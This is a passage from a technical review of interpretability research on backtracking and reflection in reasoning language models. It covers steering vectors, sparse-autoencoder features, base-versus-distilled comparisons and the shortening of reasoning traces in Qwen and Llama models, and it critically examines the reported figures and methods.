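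The paper also defines L as the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, but does not specify the reference distribution. The reference must differ from the model's own prediction, because the published scores are not zero. The divergence between a prediction and itself is zero, which is its minimum, so its slope there is also zero and the formula would give every vector a score of zero.

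These are the layers they chose, with relative depth in brackets:

| Behaviour | Llama-8B (32 layers) | Qwen-1.5B (28 layers) | Qwen-14B (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 12 (38%) | 17 (61%) | 29 (60%) |
| Uncertainty | 12 (38%) | 18 (64%) | 29 (60%) |
| Example testing | 12 (38%) | 15 (54%) | 29 (60%) |
| Adding knowledge | 12 (38%) | 18 (64%) | 24 (50%) |

In Llama all four behaviours share layer 12, and in Qwen-14B three of the four share layer 29, so the depth seems more specific to the model than to backtracking.

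Choosing the layer in Llama also took some judgement. Venhoff and colleagues ignored the early layers, despite their high scores, because the vectors there resembled the embeddings of particular tokens (the vectors the model first uses to represent each word). Steering at such a layer might amount to inserting a word. The Qwen-14B vectors showed no such pattern. Excluding the early layers seems sensible, but the paper gives no numerical cutoff, and a different cutoff might have led them to choose a different layer.

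### Steering on 50 new tasks

The main test used 50 tasks that were not used to extract the vectors. In all three models, adding the vector for any of four behaviours (backtracking, uncertainty, example testing and adding knowledge) raised the share of text with that behaviour, and subtracting it lowered the share. The central result is that the same method could increase or decrease each behaviour in two model families.

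The size of the changes is harder to determine. The paper plots them as bars without printed values, on a scale of 0 to 70%, and the text describes negative steering only as suppressing or significantly reducing the behaviours. The attribution scores can't fill this gap, because a large change in the next-token prediction need not mean more backtracking over a whole response. For backtracking, their scale runs to about 5 in Llama-8B but only to about 0.6 in Qwen-14B and 0.4 in Qwen-1.5B, and Llama-8B's larger range comes partly from the rejected early layers.

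The sample is also small for a rare behaviour. At one backtracking sentence per response, 50 unsteered responses contain about 50 such sentences. That is enough to detect a large change, but not to compare the strength of the effect precisely across models.

The measure is the share of sentences that backtrack, so it also depends on how many other sentences the response contains. A trace with one backtracking sentence out of 25 scores 4%. If steering shortens the trace to ten sentences and leaves that one in place, the score rises to 10% without any additional backtracking.

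The result would have been stronger with a comparison to random vectors of equal length, a measure of accuracy under steering, and a test of each vector's effect on behaviours other than its own, such as the uncertainty vector's effect on backtracking. GPT-4o's labels also define both the vectors and the score. If GPT-4o tends to label any sentence with "Wait" as backtracking, the extraction will find a "Wait" direction, and that direction will score well on the test.

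The paper prints only one steered example in full, which applies the adding-knowledge vector in Qwen-14B to a question about the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. With positive steering, the model recites facts about decks and the hypergeometric distribution. With negative steering, it goes straight to the calculation and gives the number of cards that are not hearts as 27 instead of 39. One example can't show that steering caused the mistake, but it shows why reporting accuracy would have been useful.

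### How separate the directions are

An appendix gives the cosine similarities between the behaviours' vectors in two of the models. Each one compares two vectors from the same model, so the values can be compared across models.

| Pair of vectors | Llama-8B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking and uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Backtracking and deduction | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty and deduction | 0.49 | 0.64 |
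| Backtracking and restating the task | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Backtracking and adding knowledge | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the directions are largely orthogonal and that backtracking and uncertainty are fundamentally different mechanisms. The backtracking results only weakly support this. In Qwen-14B, the backtracking and uncertainty vectors have a cosine of 0.78, so they are 39 degrees apart and 61% of the squared length of one lies along the other. Adding the backtracking vector therefore largely amounts to adding the uncertainty vector. Without the missing cross-comparison, we can't tell whether the remaining part is what produces backtracking.

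The overlap with deduction is more surprising, since deduction is ordinary reasoning and makes up half of the text. It suggests that the vectors share something unrelated to any one behaviour. Each vector is a deviation from an overall mean, and if the labelled passages made up all the text behind that mean, their deviations would have to cancel out when weighted by frequency. Some vectors would then point away from others. Yet all ten published cosines are positive in both models. (The appendix leaves out example testing, but a behaviour with 6% of the sentences could hardly balance the other five.)

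Token selection is a likely source of the common part. The procedure favours the beginnings of passages, so every vector may contain a component for "a new step starts here". The overall mean may also include text outside the labelled passages, such as the task itself. Such a shared component would help explain why different behaviours peak at the same layers. Subtracting the mean over the other labelled passages, instead of the overall mean, would remove much of it.

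The Llama and Qwen-14B columns partly match. The same three pairs have the highest cosines, in the same order, and every cosine is higher in Qwen-14B. Some similarity would be expected because both columns use the same labels and token selection.

### Two model families, one teacher

Llama and Qwen started from different weights and training data. Both have a working direction, so the result is not peculiar to one base model. The recipe also works at 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters.

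Venhoff and colleagues never moved a vector from one model to another, so their result does not show that the models have the same direction. It also does not show that reasoning models in general have such directions, because all three distilled models learned from the same DeepSeek samples. A model that learned only to imitate the style of those samples would also develop an internal signal that a sentence in that style comes next, and difference of means would find it.

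Later work on the distills has the same limitation, including Ward and colleagues' work on the base-model vector and Yan and colleagues' work on controlling reflection. Venhoff and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to models trained with reinforcement learning, and name QwQ as an example.

The 1,000-token limit restricts the result further. DeepSeek-R1 averaged almost nine times as many tokens on competition mathematics. The tasks here are easier, but any trace that reaches the limit loses its ending, where a model would normally review a finished answer. None of the six labels covers such reviews either, so these experiments provide much more evidence about changing course early in a trace than about self-verification.

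### Features that raise or lower "Wait"

Two other groups studied R1-Distill-Llama-8B using sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what each feature responds to only after training. They therefore don't need to label passages before looking for directions, but both groups still used words such as "wait" to decide which features to examine.

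Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained a dictionary of 65,536 features at layer 19. They scored each feature by how much of its activity falls near ten words typical of reasoning traces, and kept the top 200. After reading examples by hand, they judged that 46 of these track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. None of the 46 had a counterpart in a dictionary trained on the base model. However, a counterpart needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so the test would miss a feature whose direction had shifted during fine-tuning.

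On benchmarks, they only amplified features. Amplifying one feature lengthened traces by 13.7% on the 2024 AIME (a mathematics competition), 20.5% on MATH-500 and 13.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Amplifying feature 3942 shortened AIME traces from about 12,400 tokens to 11,100. The largest gain in accuracy came from feature 61104, which they interpret as uncertainty. Amplifying it raised the AIME score from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. It also made traces slightly shorter on all three benchmarks, although one might expect more uncertainty to lengthen them.

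Galichin and colleagues used negative steering strengths only to generate texts from which GPT-4o could describe what each feature does. Some of the descriptions mention self-correction and backtracking. However, they did not count backtracking at either positive or negative strengths, so their results support the claim that steering can control the length of a trace, but not that it can both increase and decrease backtracking.

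In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder, a single dictionary of features shared by the base model and the distilled model, at layer 15. They used a version of attribution patching to estimate how much each of its 32,768 features contributes to the probability of "wait" as the next token, and kept the 50 that raise it most and the 50 that lower it most. Part of their data came from the 500 traces that Venhoff and colleagues had released for the distilled model, only 193 of which contain "wait".

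Troitskii and colleagues steered with each of the 100 features at ten strengths, five positive and five negative, on a single prompt about finding three primes that add up to 100. Subtracting features that promote "wait" made the word disappear. Adding them often made the model repeat "WaitWait" over and over, and the first "wait" came slightly later on average, which they attributed to steering too strongly. Adding features that suppress "wait" delayed its first appearance considerably, and subtracting them brought it forward. Steering with some of these suppressing features led the model to start again from an earlier step or express uncertainty. Several features made the model finish its answer when steered in one direction and continue reasoning when steered in the other.

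Steering with these features can increase or decrease the model's use of "wait", sometimes along with recognisable changes of course, but the evidence for both directions comes from one prompt. A follow-up tested four features on 100 mathematics problems. It used only positive strengths and steered only the first 100 tokens, because steering throughout had degraded the text. Median response length grew by between 21% and 45%. Accuracy stayed near the 81% baseline for the three suppressing features and fell to 61% for the promoting one.

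The studies also worked at different depths in the same model: 38% of the way through for Venhoff and colleagues, 47% for Troitskii and colleagues, and 59% for Galichin and colleagues. All three could change the model's behaviour, so a difference in the depth used for two models is weak evidence that the models handle backtracking differently.

Features chosen for their link to certain words may simply detect those words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted a few of the tokens associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and the inserted tokens activated 45% to 90% of the candidate "reasoning features", depending on the combination. A language model wrote further counterexamples for the remaining features, and no feature passed all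 the tests. Ma and colleagues point out that steering with a feature that detects "wait" can make a model write the word more often even if the feature has nothing to do with backtracking.

They trace the problem partly to the penalty that keeps dictionaries sparse. In a simple version of their model, the penalty shrinks every component of an activation by a fixed amount, say 0.5, and sets anything smaller to zero. Suppose "wait" contributes a component of size 3 along one direction, while the reasoning behind it has the same total size but is spread evenly over 100 directions, at 0.3 each. The penalty reduces the word's component to 2.5 and sets all 100 of the reasoning's components to zero. Difference of means has no such penalty, so a vector like the one from Venhoff and colleagues can keep the spread-out reasoning, but it also keeps the word.

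## What base models share with reasoning models, and what training adds

Ward and colleagues computed a steering vector for R1-Distill-Llama-8B by averaging only over tokens that come before "Wait", which keeps the word itself out of the vector. They then computed the vector from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which does not backtrack at all, and it still made the distilled model backtrack. Something that can trigger backtracking therefore exists before any training on reasoning traces, which leaves open what that training adds.

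### A vector from a model that does not backtrack

Ward and colleagues applied the original difference-of-means recipe to traces for 300 prompts, labeled by GPT-4o, with two changes. First, they changed which tokens they used. They tried many windows and steering strengths, and the best window at layer 10 ran from about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began. This is usually the start of the previous sentence, so the model has not yet finished the sentence it is about to question. Vectors from this window worked better than those from the backtracking passage itself.

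The second change was the source of the activations. A language model can read text that it would never have written, so Ward and colleagues ran the same traces through both the base model and the distilled model and recorded the activations at the same tokens. This gave them one vector per model, and they added each vector to each model:

| Vector computed from | Added to the distilled model | Added to the base model |
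|---|---|---|
| Base model | Much more backtracking | No backtracking |
| Distilled model | Much more backtracking, to a similar degree | No backtracking |

The effect of steering depends heavily on which model receives the vector and very little on which model it came from. The base model's vector and the distilled model's vector both worked best around layer 10 of 32. The base model's vector did well even though the search over windows used vectors from the distilled model.

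The cosine between the two vectors is about 0.74. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ward, Lin and colleagues call the vectors nearly identical, which overstates the similarity. A cosine of 0.74 is an angle of 42 degrees, and only 55% of the squared length of one vector lies along the other. The cosine is still far above chance, since two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

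Chance is too low a baseline, though. The distilled model began with the base model's weights, and both models read the same tokens, so almost any difference-of-means vector should be similar in both. The cosine between the two models' deduction vectors would be a better baseline. Without that comparison, the steering result is the stronger evidence of a shared representation.

### Noise also produces "Wait"

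Ward and colleagues compared the base model's vector with five other interventions on the distilled model:

- adding the mean activation
- adding random Gaussian noise
- adding a scaled copy of the activation to itself, which makes it longer without turning it
- adding a vector for deduction
- adding a vector for setting up the problem

The backtracking vector raised the share of "wait" well above all five comparison conditions. Unexpectedly, noise also made the word more frequent while the text stayed coherent. The post calls this effect small, and the paper leaves it for future work.

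The noise probably leads to "Wait" through something other than the backtracking direction. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has only about 1/64 of its length along any one direction, so the noise would have to be about 64 times as long as the steering vector to push as far along the backtracking direction. Ward and colleagues also report that small pushes along that direction do little.

Noise may cause extra backtracking by introducing real errors into the calculation, which the model then goes back to correct. Or it may blur the next-token prediction, so that words that are often close runners-up, such as "Wait" in a distilled model, get chosen more often. Counting words can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing the sentences just before the extra "Waits" might, because they should contain more mistakes if the first explanation is right.

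### What the direction might represent

The vector might simply promote the word "Wait" at the output. To check, Ward and colleagues multiplied it by the model's output matrix W_U and averaged the result over a set B of backtracking tokens:

s(v) = (1/|B|) Σ (W_U v)ₜ, summed over the tokens t in B

Vectors from the base model's early and middle layers do not have significant positive scores. Vectors from its later layers do, but they steer less well.

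The set B contains every token with "wait" or "but" in it, which, taken literally, would include "button" and "attribute" and dilute the score. The later vectors still score clearly above zero, so the test can evidently detect a vector that promotes "wait" or "but", and the low score at layer 10 is informative.

It rules out a representation that directly raises the probability of "Wait", but not a prediction of an interruption that the remaining 22 layers convert into "Wait". The base model was given traces from a model that backtracks, and base models are good at continuing patterns from earlier in a text. Its activations might partly reflect a prediction that this kind of writer is about to change course. Ward and colleagues favour the explanation that the activations represent a more abstract concept upstream of backtracking. They tested "uncertainty" as a candidate, but the results were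 inconclusive.

The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking. Ward and colleagues shaded each token in one unsteered trace by its activation along the direction. The shading covers much of the text, including many passages with no backtracking nearby. They also found backtracking where the direction was absent. They suggest that the direction is one of several signals the model combines.

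As a toy example, suppose a model backtracks when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ exceeds 5, and each signal is normally 1. If steering raises x₁ by 1, the total is 4 and nothing changes, but if it raises x₁ by 3, the total is 6 and the model backtracks. Without steering, the total passes 5 mostly when several signals rise together, so x₁ alone predicts backtracking poorly. This matches the findings that the direction works at moderate strengths but not small ones, and that it detects backtracking poorly. A threshold on a single signal could explain the first finding but not the second.

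### One direction, two uses

Ward and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on reasoning traces left the layers that write the direction largely unchanged but changed how later layers read it. In their view, the base model already represented some information that it used for other purposes, and the distilled model learned to backtrack in response to it.

If this is right, a steering vector's effect depends on both the vector and the model receiving it. A vector may fail in a second model because that model lacks the representation, or because it has the representation but uses it for something else. The base Llama would be an example of the latter.

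There is a duller explanation that the published measurements do not exclude. Suppose that the log-odds of "Wait" as the next token are −12 in the base model and −4 in the distilled model, and that steering adds 3 in both:

| Model | Chance of "Wait" before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 in 163,000 | 1 in 8,100 |
| Distilled | 1.8% | 27% |

Steering multiplies the odds of "Wait" by about 20 in both models, but word counts would show a large effect in the distilled model and none in the base model. In this case, both models use the direction in the same way, and training has only made "Wait" more likely in general. Measuring the probability of "Wait" in the steered base model, even where it never writes the word, would help decide between the two accounts.

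Vectors for other purposes also remain partly effective after fine-tuning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector at each layer, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They then transferred the vectors between related models and scored them on a scale where 0 is no gain and 1 is the gain from the receiving model's own vectors.

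| Models | Base model's vectors in the instruction-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model's vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

The vectors transferred better from a base model to its descendant than from the descendant to the base. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse, with a score of −0.34, even though the two models share ancestry. None of these models is a distilled reasoning model, and the reward was for accuracy rather than backtracking, so the table supports only the general idea that related models share many directions.

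### Building a hybrid model

Ward and colleagues' vector fails to make base Llama backtrack, but another vector might succeed. Difference of means captures how two sets of activations differ, but it doesn't optimise the vector to change what a model writes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to do that in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They wanted to know how much of a reasoning model they could rebuild by steering its base model, without changing any weights.

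They began by letting the reasoning model's own activations define the behaviours. In the first version of the work, they collected traces on 12,102 exam questions, split them into about 430,000 sentences and averaged the activations within each sentence. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder on the averages:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the average activation for a sentence, x̂ is the reconstruction, and TopK keeps the three largest features and sets the others to zero. The chosen dictionaries have only 5 to 25 features, compared with tens of thousands in dictionaries for individual tokens, so each feature has to represent a broad category of sentence, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. A language model names each category based on the sentences that most activate its feature.

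Next, they trained a category vector in the base model for each category. They took the 8,192 sentences that activated the feature most strongly, kept the 2,048 that the base model found least predictable, and adjusted a vector v by gradient descent to make those sentences more probable:

minimise L(v) = −Σ log p_base(xₜ | earlier text, with v added)

The sum runs over the tokens xₜ of the chosen sentences. The final loss L(v) indicates how far a single vector can move the base model toward writing sentences of that category. The method also uses one general bias vector that belongs to no category.

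At each token of an answer, the hybrid model uses the dictionary to identify the most active category, then adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. The first version also tries several steering strengths and keeps the candidate token to which the reasoning model assigns the highest probability.

In this last step, the reasoning model selects the next token when two steering strengths lead to different ones. Some of its knowledge can therefore enter the answer, so the hybrid gets more help than the phrase "steered base model" suggests.

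The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovers:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the first version reports 63.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, 84.4% for the hybrid and 86.4% for QwQ-32B. The hybrid recovers 21.0 of the 23.0 points between Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, or 91%.

### From 91% to about 20%

In the first version, released in October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues emphasized the 91% figure and the fact that the hybrid steered only 12% of tokens. They concluded that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in pre-training and learn when to use them in later training. They thought this might also be true of distillation.

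The ICML 2026 version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* kept the title but reached a different conclusion. It now covers nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Hybrids recover roughly 76% of the gap for the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which learned only by reinforcement learning, about 20% for QwQ-32B, and 11% for four DeepSeek distills. The paper now concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use the mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones.

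The three siblings built on Qwen2.5-32B give the fairest comparison:

| Reasoning model | Training | Recovery on MATH-500, October 2025 | Recovery, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL only | Not included | About 76% on average for its group of four |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation only | 57% | About 11% on average for its group of four |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning and RL | 91% | About 20% |

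QwQ-32B was at first the best example for the original thesis but became a poor one, and its classification also changed. An intermediate abstract of the 2026 paper lists five RL-trained and four distilled models, evidently counting QwQ as RL-trained. The final abstract lists four of each and one mixed model. The mixed label fits QwQ's training better, since Qwen fine-tuned it before applying reinforcement learning. It also makes the contrast between RL-trained and distilled models tidier, because QwQ's result is much closer to those of the distilled models than to Open-Reasoner-Zero's.

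The method also changed between the versions. For instance, the dictionary for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B shrank from 25 categories to 15. So it is hard to say which change caused the drop for QwQ. A fall from 91% to about 20% within one research project suggests that the figures, both old and new, depend heavily on the procedure.

### What the ablations say

The first version tested which parts of the QwQ hybrid mattered by removing or scrambling them. The recovery figures below are calculated from its MATH-500 accuracies.

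| What the base model receives | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector and real category vectors, with the category chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

The bias vector alone accounts for almost two-thirds of the improvement, without steering toward any particular behaviour. Adding the right vectors at the right moments gains another 7.6 points, while adding random vectors, or the right vectors at the wrong moments, gains about a point at most.

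This supports the claim that both content and timing matter, but they account for the smaller part of the 91%. The same base model, with the same prompt, scored 59.4% in the comparison with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 63.4% in the comparison with QwQ, so scores can differ by four points without any steering. The 7.6 points are probably a real effect, but with this much variation they can't be split exactly between content and timing.

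### New mechanisms or badly fitted vectors

The 2026 abstract supports its contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation with two findings: the difference in recovery, and the far lower loss that category vectors reach when the categories come from purely RL-trained models. It calls these findings independent. They are different measurements, but recovery depends partly on how well the vectors work, because a hybrid will do badly if it relies on a vector that can't get the base model to write a certain kind of sentence.

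The authors' alternative explanation is that the vectors for the distilled models were poorly optimised. Results from the first version make this a serious possibility, because a wider search over steering settings improved the hybrids even though the mechanisms in the base models had not changed. On MATH-500, the wider search raised the share of the gap recovered by the hybrid for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from 38.7% to 58.2%. The hybrid for R1-Distill-Llama-8B went from 5.4 points below the unsteered base model to 1.8 points above it.

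Style is another possible explanation. Typical Open-Reasoner-Zero sentences read like a textbook, such as "Now, perform the multiplication:", while R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B writes sentences like "Wait, but wait." A base model probably needs little steering to produce the textbook style. The training objective measures the probability of exact wording, so a vector for a distilled model has to reproduce DeepSeek's conversational style as well as the reasoning step, and a constant vector may not be able to do both. In that case, a high loss would reflect the unfamiliar style, even if the base model could carry out the step.

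These possibilities weaken the claim about distillation more than the claim about reinforcement learning. When steering recovers most of the gap, the base model must have been able to do much of the work, apart from whatever help came from the reasoning model's choices. But a missing ability is only one of several possible explanations when steering fails. Sinii and colleagues add some independent support for the claim about reinforcement learning, because adding their trained vectors at every layer could match full fine-tuning while every original weight stayed frozen.

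To test the distillation claim, one could rewrite the distilled traces in plain textbook prose, keeping every step, and train the category vectors again. If the loss falls to the level of Open-Reasoner-Zero, style was the main obstacle. If it stays high, the case for new mechanisms is much stronger.

### Recovered accuracy is not recovered backtracking

Even a complete recovery of accuracy would not show that the base model had learned to backtrack, because accuracy can rise without the model reconsidering its answer. Sinii and colleagues found that training a vector at only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half the gap to full training. The vector mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. When they removed the vector and started the answer with "To", accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,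 the favoured word was "Step" and the effect was weaker.

The hybrid's gains also seem to come largely from ordinary steps. In the first version, stating known equations, presenting conclusions, numerical computation and planning made up 87% of the steering in the QwQ hybrid on MATH-500. The planning category may include some reflection, since its leading example is "Let me think again." For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, evaluating expressions alone accounted for 43%. The QwQ hybrid's solutions averaged about 920 tokens, which leaves little room for extended reconsideration.

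The categories themselves say more about backtracking. Nobody told the dictionaries to look for it, so it is informative to see which models produced a category for checking or changing course. These are the closest matches in the 2026 version:

| Reasoning model | Closest category | Leading example |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Self-checking | "Wait, hold on, is that correct?" |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reevaluation signals | "Wait, but wait." |
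| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Metacognitive markers | "Hmm, … let me try to think it through." |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Verifying intermediate results | "Hmm, that seems correct." |
| QwQ-32B | Metacognitive check-ins | "Let me think." |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Evaluating options | "But this scenario is less likely given that it's specified as a 'neon tube.'" |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B and 7B | None | None |

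All four distills and QwQ have a category for pausing or checking. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also has a separate category for confirming a result, with "That seems right" as its example. The three larger Open-Reasoner-Zero models have no category as explicit as these. The closest is a category in the 32B model for weighing possible answers.

Open-Reasoner-Zero may still backtrack without having a category for it. A dictionary with 10 or 15 categories can group a rare behaviour with a common one, and because the categories partly follow wording, a model that checks its work without saying "Wait" may not get a category for it. But the hybrids do best for the models whose categories contain the least backtracking and worst for those with the most. The 76% recovery in Open-Reasoner-Zero is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning activates a backtracking mechanism already present in the base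 model.

A direct test would be to steer base Llama with only the trained self-checking vector and have a judge separate real revisions from empty checks. Ward and colleagues found that their difference-of-means vector does not produce backtracking in base Llama, but a vector trained on the output might. If it did, the base model would have a way to backtrack that the difference-of-means vector did not activate.

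For now, the two lines of work are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Both cover Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled descendant. Ward and colleagues found a usable signal in the base model that did not lead to backtracking there, and the first hybrid for the same pair recovered only 3.5% of the gap on MATH-500. The base model could well have the signal but not respond to it by backtracking. Distillation would then have both "repurposed" an old representation and "installed" a new mechanism that connects it to backtracking.

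## Suppressing reflection in Qwen3 and QwQ

Most steering experiments on QwQ and Qwen3 come from researchers who want shorter reasoning traces. Long traces take a lot of compute, and many of the checks only confirm an answer the model has already reached. The researchers look for a single reflection direction, the average difference between steps that check, express doubt or change course and steps that continue the reasoning. They mostly steer away from it and count the tokens saved.

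### SEAL and ReflCtrl

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, cut each trace at blank lines and sort the steps by keyword. A step that begins with "Wait" or contains a phrase like "make sure" or "seems right" counts as reflection. A step that begins with "Alternatively" or mentions "another approach" counts as a transition, and everything else as execution. Using traces for 1,000 training problems, they average the activations at the blank lines for each kind of step and subtract:

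S = mean(execution) − mean(reflection and transition)

This vector points away from reflection, so adding it suppresses reflection. Chen and colleagues add S at every blank line, where the activation determines how the next step begins. They steer only layer 20 of 28 in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B, and only layer 55 of 64 in QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier release of QwQ.

With greedy decoding, steering shortened the preview model's traces on MATH-500 by 19%, and accuracy went from 90.4% to 91.0%. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had the largest accuracy gain, from 67.0% to 78.0%. Most of that gain disappeared with random sampling, where the unsteered model scored 79.9% and the steered one 81.6%. Greedy decoding can cause a small model to recheck its work endlessly, so the vector may have helped mainly by preventing such loops.

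Chen and colleagues also report sampled results for a model they list as QwQ-32B. Its much longer traces on MATH-500 suggest that it is the later release. Steering cut these traces from 3,650 tokens to 3,160 and raised accuracy from 91.1% to 92.5%. Lowering the probability of words like "wait" and "alternatively" instead of steering gave 3,150 tokens and 92.1%, so the vector shortened traces no more than this simple penalty did. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the vector shortened traces more than the penalty did, from 5,610 tokens to 4,959 rather than 5,169.

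ReflCtrl, by Yan and colleagues, uses a similar keyword list but takes activations from the first token of each step. That token is often "Wait", so the vector includes information about the word itself. The vector has separate parts for attention and the feed-forward network in each layer. Yan and colleagues multiply it by a strength λ and add it in all layers except the first six and last six. Negative values of λ suppress reflection.

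They steer only where a new step starts, because steering every token reduced accuracy at high strengths. They describe this position in two ways, as the blank line before the step and as the step's first token. Only steering at the blank line could directly prevent a step from opening with "Wait", because the model has already chosen the first token by the time it processes that token.

Their results for QwQ-32B on MATH-500 cover both suppression and promotion:

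| Strength λ | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.96 | 2,993 | 92.7% |
| −0.48 | 3,253 | 92.6% |
| 0 | 3,786 | 93.1% |
| +0.48 | 5,029 | 93.1% |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, QwQ also took steadily fewer reflective steps as λ became more negative. This is good evidence that a working reflection direction exists outside DeepSeek's distilled models.

The direction behaves differently across models. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether an answer was correct from the activations' components along the direction. Its AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC was 0.850 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 0.772 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but only 0.564 in QwQ. QwQ's figure is imprecise because it gets few GSM8K problems wrong, but the link between reflection and uncertainty that Yan and colleagues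 emphasise is still much weaker there.

### How much of the saving is reflection

A shorter trace need not contain less reflection, so Yan and colleagues counted the tokens in reflective and other steps separately. They did this for two small distilled models on GSM8K, at λ = −0.96:

| Model | Tokens in reflective steps | Tokens in other steps |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 775 → 113 (−85%) | 1,141 → 636 (−44%) |
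| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 492 → 120 (−76%) | 997 → 660 (−34%) |

Reflection falls by about twice the percentage that other reasoning does, but the absolute reductions are closer. The 7B model produced 372 fewer tokens of reflection and 337 fewer tokens of other reasoning, so nearly half the reduction came from steps that keyword matching classifies as ordinary.

Some of those steps were probably part of the reflection. After "Wait, let me check", a model often recalculates in a new paragraph that contains no keyword. The keywords also miss many other reflective steps, and in R1-Distill-Llama-8B they caught only 59% of those that a judge model identified. But some of the lost tokens may have been useful reasoning, and the counts don't distinguish these cases. There is no similar breakdown for QwQ.

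### Reflection Steering, stage by stage

*Reflection Steering* tries to remove reflection without disturbing the rest of the reasoning. It first computes a raw vector, d_raw, at each layer by taking the usual difference of means, reflective minus non-reflective, over all the tokens of the labelled steps.

The second stage cleans this vector in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. With the leading k directions as the columns of a matrix Q, the method keeps only the part of the vector that lies among them:

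d_pca = QQᵀ d_raw

The idea is that a real difference in behaviour should show up among the main directions of variation, while sampling noise spreads over all of them. The method then removes whatever the vector shares with the average activation. If μ is the mean of all the labelled activations, rescaled to length one, then

d = (d_pca − μμᵀd_pca) / ‖d_pca − μμᵀd_pca‖

For example, if d_pca = (3, 4) and μ = (0, 1), the subtraction leaves (3, 0), and rescaling gives d = (1, 0).

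The third stage chooses layers. Small edits tend to grow as they pass through a model. In a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, edits at 43 of 44 layers were larger by the final layer. The method therefore steers one layer at a time on 20 problems and counts markers of reflection. It keeps a layer only if steering there reduces the count at every strength, reduces it more at higher strengths, and never causes a repetition loop. This left 14 of 44 candidate layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 2 of 34 in Qwen3-8B, and 6 layers in QwQ-32B.

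The last stage is projection removal at the chosen layers. The main experiments use α = 0.7, which removes 30% of the component along d.

The second stage makes d perpendicular to the average activation, so the average component along d is zero and removal moves components toward their average. Without this stage, zero could be far from the average. If a third of the labelled tokens are reflective and average +2 along d, the others must average −1. With α = 0.7, these averages become +1.4 and −0.7, so reflective tokens move away from reflection but ordinary tokens move slightly toward it. Stronger removal may therefore not keep shortening the trace. In Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH-500, α = 0.3 cut thinking tokens by 29.6%, while full removal cut them by 26.5% and caused 1.1% of responses to loop.

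### Savings in three models

The paper tests MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers.

| Model | Benchmark | Thinking tokens | Saving | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH-500 | 4,679 → 3,657 | 21.8% | 95.1% → 94.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPQA-Diamond | 7,091 → 5,605 | 21.0% | 71.9% → 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 4,345 → 4,060 | 6.6% | 93.6% → 93.2% |
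| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 8,485 → 7,670 | 9.6% | 57.6% → 56.1% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 3,617 → 2,662 | 26.4% | 75.6% → 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 7,599 → 6,401 | 15.8% | 65.2% → 63.1% |

Traces became shorter and accuracy fell slightly in all six cases. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH-500, a statistical test supports the conclusion that accuracy changed by less than one point in either direction. The test does not support that conclusion on GPQA-Diamond, where the estimated loss is 1.5 points.

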